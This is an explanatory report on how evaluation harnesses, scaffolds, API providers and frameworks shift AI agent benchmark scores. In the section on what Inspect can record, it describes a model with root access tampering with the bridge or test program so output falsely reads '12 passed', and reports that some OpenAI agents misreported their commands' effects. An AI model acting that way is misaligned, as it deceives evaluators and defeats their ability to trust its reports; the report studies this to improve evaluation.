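Since March 2026, Inspect SWE has also retried Claude Code's refusals and unexpected crashes, up to three times each by default, according to Meridian Labs (2026). If a model refused a task 20% of the time and each attempt were independent, it would refuse the first attempt and all three retries in 0.16% of cases. A model that refuses once is probably more likely to refuse again, so the retries would reduce refusals by less than this. But they can still make a model seem more willing to do a task than it would be for a user who asked once.

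### Tools that run outside the sandbox

A closed container doesn't stop tools that run on the model provider's servers, so the bridge withholds the provider's web search, web page retrieval and code execution tools unless the evaluator grants them. It logs a warning when it withholds a tool, because otherwise the evaluator couldn't tell whether the tool was missing or the model just didn't use it.

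Most Inspect SWE agents, however, allow web search by default. An evaluator could set "network_mode: none", start Claude Code with the standard options and wrongly assume that the agent is offline. On a SWE-bench Pro task, the agent might then find the published fix by searching the web. To prevent this, the evaluator can add "WebSearch" to Claude Code's list of disallowed tools. Meridian Labs' *codex cli* gives "web_search" as the equivalent entry for Codex CLI.

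Allowing search makes models harder to compare. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* advises evaluators who use OpenAI's search to also name an outside search service if they test other developers' models. Two models in the same scaffold may then use different search services, so a difference in their scores could partly reflect the quality of the search results.

Images and documents could open another route to the internet. If a request contained a web address in place of an image, something outside the sandbox would have to fetch the image. The bridge accepts only files whose contents are in the request itself.

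Evaluators can also give the agent a tool that runs on the host, such as a search of an internal database. Inspect offers these "bridged tools" through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Inspect runs a bridged tool call only if that exact call appeared in a model response, and only once for each time it appeared. This prevents a program in the container from using the tool on its own.

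The rule causes a problem for Codex CLI. With most current GPT models, Codex CLI has the model write a short program that calls the tools, so the model's response contains only a request to run the program. Inspect finds no matching request for the calls inside the program and denies them all. The run continues, and the only signs are an error for each call and a message in the log. If the task depends on the tool, the agent will probably fail, and a reader could easily blame the model.

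An evaluator can turn the rule off for the affected tools, but Inspect then no longer guarantees that the model asked for each call. Anyone who has to approve tool calls will review the whole program rather than each use of the tool.

### What Inspect can record

Suppose the model's response contains a tool call for Claude Code to run a project's tests. Inspect records this call directly because it is part of the response. Claude Code then runs the tests in the container, and its next request to the model contains the output "12 passed". Inspect also records that text, but it didn't run the tests and can't check the result. UK AISI therefore describes the transcript as the agent's own account of its tool use.

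This matters most if a model might try to deceive the evaluator. A model that gains root access could interfere with the bridge inside the container and change the responses the agent receives. It could also misreport the effects of its commands, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July.

UK AISI recommends a native agent for a reliable record of tool calls. A native agent runs within Inspect, as the built-in react() does, so Inspect itself sends each command into the sandbox and records the output. This record is stronger evidence, but it still depends on the software in the container. An agent with root access could replace the test program with one that always prints "12 passed", and Inspect would record the false output.

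However, testing a native agent can't measure how well Claude Code itself works. The weaker record may be acceptable when a scorer checks the final state of the files or a database, because the score doesn't depend on what the agent reported. It is harder to accept when a grader reads the transcript or investigators need to find out how the agent got its answer.

Inspect also records tool events differently for the two kinds of agent. It records a separate event for each command a native agent runs. For a bridged agent, it records events only for tools that run on the host, and only since October 21, 2026. An analyst who counted tool events could wrongly conclude that Claude Code had barely used its tools.

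### Faults in the bridge

Inspect converts each request and response, and a mistake in the conversion can make an agent look less capable than it is. UK AISI fixed several such faults in the autumn of 2026:

| Fixed in version | Fault | Possible effect on a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.262, September 2 | Anthropic's service silently discarded some blocks of instructions because the bridge hadn't kept them separate | The agent ignores rules it never received |
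| 0.3.262, September 2 | One slow request could stop the bridge from ever answering again | The agent waits until time runs out |
| 0.3.263, September 3 | Some responses that hit the token limit appeared complete | The agent acts on half an answer |
| 0.3.264, September 16 | Agents using one of OpenAI's request formats stalled after the model's first tool call | The agent fails almost every task that needs tools |
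| 0.3.278, October 9 | Some provider errors reached the agent as malformed successes | The agent can't tell that it should try again |
| 0.3.287, October 31 | When a bridged agent reached its own limit, Inspect ended the whole attempt | Later steps of the attempt never run |

UK AISI doesn't say in its notes how often these faults occurred or how much they changed scores. Some would be obvious, since an agent that stops after one tool call leaves a very short transcript. The lost instructions would be much harder to notice, because the agent would keep working and the result would look like an ordinary success or failure.

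The fixes also mean that a score needs to be reported with the version of Inspect as well as the version of the agent. According to Meridian Labs' *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026), the November 19 release of Inspect SWE requires Inspect 0.3.291 or later, so it won't install alongside a version that has these faults. Older releases of Inspect SWE may install alongside a faulty version.

### Separating the agent from its environment

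Aggarwal and colleagues' benchmark platform, cua-speedrun, instead runs the agent in one sandbox and the desktop it controls in a second. The agent requests screenshots from the second sandbox and sends it mouse and keyboard actions. After the run, a scorer checks the desktop or the record of what the agent did.

In this layout, the environment measures time and executes every action, so neither depends on the agent's own report. The record of model calls is less complete. Aggarwal and colleagues list the number of actions for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in every configuration, but the number of model responses only when the agent called the model directly, not when it ran in Codex. Inspect's bridge, by contrast, records the model calls itself and relies on the agent for the actions.

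The separation suits desktop agents because they need only screenshots and a way to send input, but Claude Code's tools are built to work on the machine where it runs.

Standardizing the environment doesn't remove the effect of the scaffold. The table compares GPT-5.6 Luna on the same 50 OSWorld tasks when a simple agent called it directly and when it ran in Codex:

| Reasoning effort | Direct calls | Codex |
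|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.8% in 74 seconds | 75.6% in 145 seconds |
| Medium | 75.6% in 119 seconds | 67.6% in 189 seconds |
| High | 81.6% in 161 seconds | 79.6% in 325 seconds |

Codex scored higher at low effort and lower at the other two levels. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two points, so the two-point gap at high effort could easily be chance. The time differences are more convincing because Codex took longer at every level, by 59% to 102%.

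The connection between the agent and the desktop can also affect the result. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection that cut the environment's processing time from 12.7 seconds to 0.3 seconds per task. GPT-6 Astra nevertheless took longer overall, averaging 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5 over five runs of the benchmark, though its score barely changed. It took longer because screenshots now arrived before programs had finished updating the screen, so the agent had to wait or look again.

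The team also tested whether the agent's clicks and keystrokes arrived correctly and found errors in several widely used tools. Evaluators could check a bridge similarly by sending it known requests and comparing them with what reaches the model.

### Leaving the proxy out of the sandbox

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), from a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tests agents on programming, web design, office work and security. Its harness can connect to a model directly or through a local proxy that translates request formats, rewrites model names and logs requests. These are among the jobs Inspect's bridge does.

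When the sandbox runs on a remote service, however, the Tencent team never puts its proxy inside, so the model service has to handle any translation itself. One combination of sandbox and connection can't work under this rule, and the harness disables it so that a run can't silently switch to another route. Keeping the proxy out leaves less software in the sandbox for an agent to interfere with. But the agent presumably needs network access to the model service, and the evaluator loses the proxy's log of the agent's requests.

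Tencent's team also fixes more settings than Inspect does by default. Every model runs at high reasoning effort with a context window (the text it can take in at once) of 200,000 tokens and no web search. Most models use their provider's defaults for settings such as temperature. The team records each model's settings because a value can come from the provider, the benchmark's connection software or the configuration of a particular run.

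The team tested seven models in both Claude Code and Tencent's own CodeBuddy Code. On the 60 security tasks, switching scaffolds changed a model's score by 8.6 points on average. GPT-5.5 rose from 64.4 in CodeBuddy Code to 77.9 in Claude Code, while MiniMax-M3 fell from 74.1 to 59.3. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 13 times in Claude Code and never in CodeBuddy Code. The scaffolds differ in their prompts and tools as well as in how they call the model, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the model connection.

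A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating it. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a harness can return that reasoning to the model on the next turn or leave it out. The Tencent team's standard setup left the reasoning out for Tencent's model, HY-3. When the team reran the 80 programming tasks with the reasoning included, HY-3's score rose from 62.9 to 66.7 in CodeBuddy Code and from 66.3 to 68.2 in Claude Code.

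With three runs of each task, the standard error of such a difference could be as high as 4.4 points, so either gain could be chance. Still, the score rose in both cases, plausibly because a model that can read its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out its plan again. In Claude Code, the higher score would move HY-3 from fifth place to fourth, ahead of MiniMax-M3, though the team didn't test whether other models would gain from the same change.

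## The same model through different API routes

After a model call leaves the sandbox, it goes to a provider, a company that runs the model and returns its response. Inspect's bridge may already have dropped some of the agent's settings, and the provider can change much more. An open-weight model, whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download, may have a dozen or more providers, each with its own hardware, software and limits. Readers can't see these differences when a score is reported with only the model's name.

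### One model from many providers

In late 2025, the research organization Epoch AI tested how much the choice of provider affects a model's score. It ran several open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-4.6, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Every model's score differed between providers, but some models' scores differed more than others.

Epoch changed only the provider and averaged four runs, but small differences between providers could still be chance. In a separate test, one model's scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, and varied about as much when Epoch repeated the same setup. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and counted the answer as wrong if every retry failed.

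Several providers rejected requests because too many had come in at once, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Others returned empty or incomplete responses. Three providers had a lower limit on response length than they advertised, so they cut off long answers even though Epoch had requested a higher limit.

Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct reasoning effort from OpenRouter for gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. This caused no error, but the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

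Because Epoch counted errors as wrong answers, its scores depend on both the model's ability and how reliably the provider answered requests. If a provider ran a model perfectly but left half the questions unanswered, a true score of 80% would become 40%. Epoch chose this rule to compare providers. For ordinary benchmark scores, it normally makes sure no errors remain before publishing. That removes the effect of rejected requests, but a wrong reasoning setting would still go unnoticed.

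Providers also served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the older Qwen3, so evaluators are most likely to encounter these faults just after a model's release, when readers most want a score.

### How faults add up over an agent's run

GPQA is a set of questions, so a faulty call spoils one answer. An agent may make a hundred calls in one run, and a fault in any of them can affect everything that follows. If a share q of calls fail in a way that ends the run, and the failures are independent, a run of k calls survives with probability

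(1 − q)^k

| Share of calls that fail | Survival over 1 call | Over 30 calls | Over 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 74.0% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |

A provider that loses 1% of calls would lower a model's score on a question set by at most one percentage point, but it would end almost two thirds of 100-call runs early.

Retries help if failures are independent. As with Claude Code's refusals, three retries would cut a 20% failure rate to 0.16%, and 85% of 100-call runs would then finish without a call failing on every attempt. But a provider that is rejecting requests may keep rejecting them for a while, and waiting uses up the agent's time limit.

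Other faults let the run continue. If the provider cuts off a response in the middle of a tool call, the agent might retry, or it might save half a file and build on it. If the reasoning effort is too low, every step may be slightly worse, with no error in the log.

Epoch repeated its provider comparison on the retail tasks of τ-bench, with GLM-4.6 playing both the customer-service agent and the customer through the same provider. A faulty provider could therefore degrade both sides of the conversation, so a low score might result from errors by the simulated customer rather than the agent.

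The request format can also affect scores. Epoch cites a claim by the developer MiniMax that performance on τ-bench was 23 points higher through its own API than through the widely used Chat Completions format. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses format. Each figure comes from the company that offers the better-scoring format.

### Compressed and substituted models

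Providers can save money by storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, each of which is one provider's offering of the model. Their scores ranged from 80.5% to 86.2% on the programming benchmark HumanEval+ and from 41.5% to 51.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. *Token Arena* attributes the mathematics gap to "Turbo" versions that use 8-bit numbers. Its summary gives that gap as 12.5 points, but these scores differ by only 9.5.

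*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that more expensive providers were faster but not more accurate, and that providers differed most on hard reasoning tasks. The program that runs the weights can also shift a score by several points, according to *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026). But the models ranked in the same order in 19 of that study's 20 combinations of program and benchmark, so the choice of program matters most when two models have close scores.

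A provider might also run a different model altogether. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tests for this with 96 requests such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Models have habitual answers, so Parikh counted how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then matched each endpoint's replies to the model most likely to have produced them. In October 2026, Parikh checked 96 endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they advertised.

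The clearest exception was an endpoint listed as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick whose answers resembled those of Google's Gemma 4. Two of its three replies identified the model as Gemma 4. It billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same as Gemma 4, while Maverick's other providers billed 15, 40 and 21. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release, but didn't address the token counts. A second endpoint seemed to be running Kimi K2.5 with its reasoning turned off, and Parikh couldn't resolve the other two cases.

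Settings varied even among endpoints that probably served the right model. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on at least 99% of calls at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on 38% at one, and on none at the other three.

An evaluator can reach such an endpoint without choosing it, because OpenRouter picks the provider unless the user names one. On the day of the audit, four of ten calls to Llama 4 Maverick went to the endpoint that was serving Gemma 4, so consecutive steps of one agent evaluation run could come from two models. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the provider and turning off OpenRouter's fallback to other providers, as Parikh did for the audit.

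A dishonest provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. This might barely change the score on a question set. If 10% of the answers came from a model that scores 50% instead of 80%, the total would fall by 3 points. But if an agent makes 50 calls per run and 10% of calls go to the cheaper model, about 99.5% of runs (1 − 0.9^50) would include at least one step by that model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this kind of partial substitution. The auditor runs the advertised model locally, calculates how improbable each of the provider's responses is under that model, and counts the extreme cases after adjusting for temperature. In simulated audits of 200 requests, with 10% answered by a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one setting,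 where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The test requires the model's weights, so outside auditors can't use it on closed models.

Some tests for model substitution give false positives. According to *AgentProv* (2026), two earlier methods wrongly reported a substitution 67% and 53% of the time when the provider had only added a system prompt. *AgentProv*'s method, which compares which tools a model calls, had an error rate of 7%.

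Model substitution seems more common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these "shadow APIs", which researchers had used in 187 papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of them, and 11 endpoints returned responses that resembled a different model from the one advertised.

The largest loss of accuracy, however, occurred with a model that still passed the identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through Google's own API and about 37% through all three resellers. The test matched all three resellers' endpoints to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one reseller's responses were noticeably further from the model's usual ones than Google's were. A benchmark score can also fail to reveal a substitute model. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues found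 that the genuine versions of these two models score within 1.7 points of each other on GPQA but 11 points apart on AIME. Evaluators therefore need to check a model's identity and its performance separately.

### When a safeguard switches the model

Developers sometimes openly switch models for safety reasons. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag risky requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that soon after the model's launch, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in Claude Code. Through the API, Fable 5 refused them unless the evaluator had turned on the same fallback.

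In tests by Vals AI, an independent evaluator, Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model ranked 94th. Correct answers from Opus 4.8 therefore made up about 38 percentage points of the higher score. The two scores on Vals AI's overall index differed by only 0.22 points, so an average can hide a large effect in one field.

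In an agent evaluation, the switch between models can happen in the middle of a task. Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, and Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 only in a separate log event. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. This difference doesn't measure the effect of switching, because the tasks that the classifiers flag may be harder or easier than the rest.

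A harness can also treat a refusal as an ordinary answer. According to Anthropic's guide to the fallback, the API marks a blocked request as successful and sets the stop reason, the field that records why a response ended, to "refusal". A harness that checks only for error codes would miss the refusal, and the scorer might mark the answer wrong.

The combination of models also changes over time. By August 2026, Anthropic had updated the biology classifier and was sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so evaluations of Fable 5 from different months may have tested different combinations. The effect could be especially large in cybersecurity, where Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates.

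Automatic switching is also on by default for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic says that evaluators can turn it off in Claude Code, but that a flagged request then pauses the conversation. In an unattended evaluation, this could leave the agent waiting until it runs out of time.

### GPT-6 Astra on two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses

The same model can score differently depending on how much of its earlier work it receives back. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules an agent has to discover. The score reflects how efficiently the agent plays compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports September 2026 scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

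The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing the conversation. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, though ARC Prize can't read that reasoning, and uses compaction, which summarizes a conversation when it grows too long.

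OpenAI had already argued for these features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives a score only for the two changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

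ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The table rounds the costs to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
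| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but this explains little of the gap, which is still 35.9 points when both harnesses use maximum effort. Effort level matters much less with the adapter, where scores vary by 3.2 points, compared with 45.2 on the Standard harness. ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, so the small differences between the adapter scores may be due to chance.

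ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. OpenAI argues that evaluations should retain reasoning because its models learn to work that way and run that way in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI benefits from this recommendation, but ARC Prize's own runs confirm that the settings have a large effect on Astra's results.

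The disagreement is partly about what the benchmark should measure. If keeping useful notes is part of the ability under test, the Standard harness is the better measure. For a company deciding whether to build an agent with OpenAI's API, the adapter score is more informative. It is less informative about ChatGPT itself, since *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that a model's API results may not hold in its chatbot.

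Comparing scores from different harnesses can overstate a model's improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the improvement on that harness was about 55 points, not 92. ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of score separately and labels each one.

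### Testing a route

An evaluator can find many of these faults by recording the model calls from a few real runs and sending the same requests through two routes, such as the developer's own API and another provider. The sample should include requests from late in a run, because short questions would miss faults in how a route handles long histories and tool results.

If both routes run the same model and assemble the prompt the same way, their input token counts should match. Extra tokens suggest a provider has added instructions, and missing tokens suggest something has dropped tool descriptions or earlier reasoning. Parikh found that 19 of 95 endpoints billed more input tokens than other providers of the same model. These included all four endpoints that had failed the identity test. The other 15 had passed it, so extra tokens alone don't prove a substitution. Equal counts don't rule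 out added text either. GPT-5 and four other closed models could give the current date, although their providers hadn't billed any tokens for it.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) presents a kit that automates part of this work for a coding competition with Gemma 4. The kit compares requests from a local setup, including the exact tokens the model receives, with the competition's published configuration. It doesn't replay requests through two live routes. Its eight checks cover, among other things, settings, tool descriptions, the labels on tool results and the model's earlier reasoning.

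Nguyen tested the checks by introducing deliberate faults, and the right check caught them in 317 of 325 runs. The eight misses were changes that left the token count the same, so only comparing the tokens themselves could reveal them. AI agents wrote the kit and other AI agents verified it, so these results haven't had an independent human review.

Responses are harder to compare than requests, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different responses to 1,000 identical requests, even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness. An evaluator should send each request several times through both routes and compare how often each stop reason occurs. If responses reach the length limit more often on one route, its limit may be lower than advertised, and extra refusals on one route may come from a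 safety classifier.

The evaluator should also compare how often the harness can parse the model's tool calls across routes. If a provider returns a call as ordinary text, the harness may treat it as a final answer and end the run. This could make a capable model fail almost every task, but a question set like GPQA would not reveal the fault.

The last step is to run a fixed set of tasks through both routes and compare the results task by task. This shows whether a difference between the routes affects the score, but it needs many runs. Nguyen ran 4,620 attempts at 231 tasks to measure the effect of four differences in the prompt and detected no change in the success rate. The largest estimated drop was 2.1 points, and the results couldn't rule out a drop of up to 5.1 points.

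Comparing tokens can reveal a fault with far fewer runs. In Nguyen's first setup, the scaffold gave tool results the wrong label because the model's name contained "gemma4". The scores looked normal: the setup solved 3 of 24 tasks in one comparison and 5 in another, while the competition's platform solved 4 each time. Nguyen also rebuilt the prompts from 114 recorded calls and compared their token counts with the server's. The counts matched for 106 calls when the prompts used the wrong label and for none when they used the correct one.

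## METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

Switching to a new evaluation framework may change the sandbox, the scaffold and the handling of model calls at once. METR did this in January 2026, when it moved its time-horizon evaluations to Inspect from Vivaria, a framework it had built in 2023. It ran several models on the same tasks in both frameworks, so its results show how much such a switch can change a score.

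*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, as a single scale for comparing models of very different ability.

### The old tasks in both frameworks

METR first compared five models on its original suite of 170 tasks. The table gives each time horizon in minutes, with its confidence interval in brackets:

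| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2 to 18.1) | 6.0 (2.8 to 12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29 to 94) | 59 (27 to 114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49 to 171) | 78 (39 to 150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56 to 247) | 164 (71 to 437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104 to 1,285) | 270 (106 to 1,258) | −7% |

Three estimates fell and two rose. Every Inspect estimate lies within the Vivaria interval for the same model, but this is weak evidence that the frameworks are equivalent. The interval for o3 is so wide that its horizon estimate could have fallen by almost half and still been inside the interval.

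The intervals are wide because they allow for the choice of tasks as well as for chance in each run. Another set of tasks might have given o3 a very different horizon. But both frameworks used the same tasks, so the uncertainty from task choice has little bearing on whether their results differ.

### What a paired test can detect

To remove the shared uncertainty, METR compared the results task by task, as Miller recommends, using a paired t-test for each model. The test starts from the difference between the model's success rates in Vivaria and Inspect on each task, and then calculates

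t = d / (s/√n)

where d is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of tasks. If t is above about 2 or below about −2, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

Pairing can make the comparison much more precise. If success rates have a standard deviation of 40 points across 170 tasks, and the two frameworks' results have a correlation of 0.95, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.3 points to 1.0 point. A 3-point difference would then be clearly significant, whereas it would not be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison.

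METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria than in Inspect, while the other three models showed no significant difference. If the framework had no effect and the five tests were independent, two or more would be significant only about 2% of the time. The frameworks might compare differently on other tasks.

The t-test found a significant difference for o3 but not for Sonnet 4.5, even though Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third and o3's fell by less. This can happen because the t-test gives every task equal weight, while the horizon depends mostly on tasks near the length where the model succeeds half the time. If the success rate there falls by 10 percentage points with each doubling of task length, a rise of 4 points makes the horizon about a third longer. A few lucky runs on long tasks could produce such a rise.

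METR also paired each model's scores in the two frameworks to look for tasks that gave different results. The average score was higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher in Inspect on 31. If each framework were equally likely to have the higher average on a task, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 caused the imbalance, since their better results in Vivaria raised the averages on many tasks.

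Only three tasks differed significantly, and 82 tests at the 5% level would produce about four significant results by chance. METR examined the tasks with the largest differences and found no pattern. The move to Inspect is therefore unlikely to have broken a particular group of tasks.

### Framework or scaffold?

METR's comparison can't show which part of the software helped GPT-4o and o3, because the scaffold changed too. METR mainly used the Triframe and Modular scaffolds in Vivaria, and it uses Triframe and ReAct, a simple tool-calling loop, in Inspect. METR describes Modular as very similar to ReAct, but similar scaffolds can still differ in their prompts or in how they present tools.

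METR's explanation is that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. That is plausible, but a difference in the containers or in how the frameworks handle errors could have had the same effect. To separate these causes, METR would have to run an identical scaffold in both frameworks at about the same time, since a provider can change how it serves a model.

### Why METR's published estimates changed

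METR changed its tasks at the same time as its framework. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. Many of the tasks it removed or updated had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or shortcuts that an agent could exploit. METR then ran three models on the new suite in both frameworks (horizons in minutes):

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 (3 to 12) | 5 (3 to 10) |
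| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (32 to 90) | 57 (30 to 101) |
| o3 | 116 (72 to 192) | 119 (73 to 201) |

Together, the two comparisons separate the effects of the new tasks and the new software on the time horizon. For o3, changing only the software lowered the horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 on the new ones. Changing only the tasks raised it by 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 in Inspect. For GPT-4o, either change alone lowered the horizon from the old figure of 9.2 minutes to about 6.

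METR concludes that the new tasks and random variation between runs account for most of the changes in its estimates, and the new framework for a relatively small share. The result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 supports this, because its horizon fell by 35% even though METR ran it on the new tasks in Vivaria, before the model was withdrawn. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5 because METR's side-by-side comparisons didn't include it. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes.

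The revision also made progress look faster. Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer ones rose, so the horizon's doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Comparing old models' horizons from the first suite with new models' horizons from the second would therefore mix progress in the models with a change in the test.

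The new suite measures strong models more precisely because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR has timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the time for the rest.

### How much a score varies between identical runs

METR doesn't say how much of the revision came from random variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this kind of variation on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers ran all 500 tasks ten times with each of the 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

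The best and worst of each combination's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points. If two equally good agents each ran once, their scores would therefore differ by more than 4 points about one time in 20.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. The standard deviation at that setting ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and exceeded 1.5 in three of the six combinations. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

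In an agent's run, one changed word can lead to a different result. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs in which Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Paginator, a component of the Django web framework. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". After "Let me search", the model looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. After "Let me check", it searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and succeeded.

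Temperature zero can also make an agent perform worse. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same scaffold. Lowering the temperature to get more stable results would have reduced the score by 11 points without making the results more stable.

Repeating the benchmark is more effective. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the 5% level, each agent needs about

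2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

runs of the benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With a σ of 1.5, a 2-point difference requires 9 runs per agent and a 1-point difference requires 36. Few evaluators run a costly agent benchmark that often, so many small differences between agents remain unproven.

### When the scaffold matters more than chance

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also tested the scaffold separately, by keeping the tasks and Inspect the same and replacing METR's usual scaffold with the model developer's own product. When METR repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated the horizons, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than ReAct did in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than Triframe did in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

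This is perhaps surprising, because Triframe and Codex work very differently. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop with longer instructions and a better tool for editing files. METR suggests that Codex and Claude Code have less of an advantage in its tests because their users normally check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

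METR also checked whether faults in its setup had lowered the two products' results. It read transcripts from tasks where the products did much worse than METR's own scaffolds, found that the scorer had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its horizon.

Other evaluators have found much larger effects. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moves SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The table compares results for five models on the same benchmark, from Bjarnason and colleagues and from Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*:

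| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 34.9% in R2E-Gym | 63.5% in nano-agent | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% in Epoch AI's scaffold | 57.6% in Agentless | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23% in SWE-Agent | 33.2% in Agentless | 10.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% without a custom scaffold | 70.2% with one | 7.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% in nano-agent | 34.4% in R2E-Gym | 3.0 |

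The Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview results are the most reliable, because each is an average of ten runs by the same team. The DeepSeek gap is between Epoch AI's result and the developer's, so other differences in setup may have contributed to it.

R2E-Gym suits DeepSWE-preview, whose developers trained it in that scaffold, but it nearly halves Devstral-2's score. At temperature zero, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of the tasks there on an average attempt, but could solve about 60% at least once in five attempts. Brand and Denain observed that some models often failed in Epoch AI's scaffold because they couldn't call its tools. METR probably saw smaller effects partly because its models could use all the scaffolds it tested.

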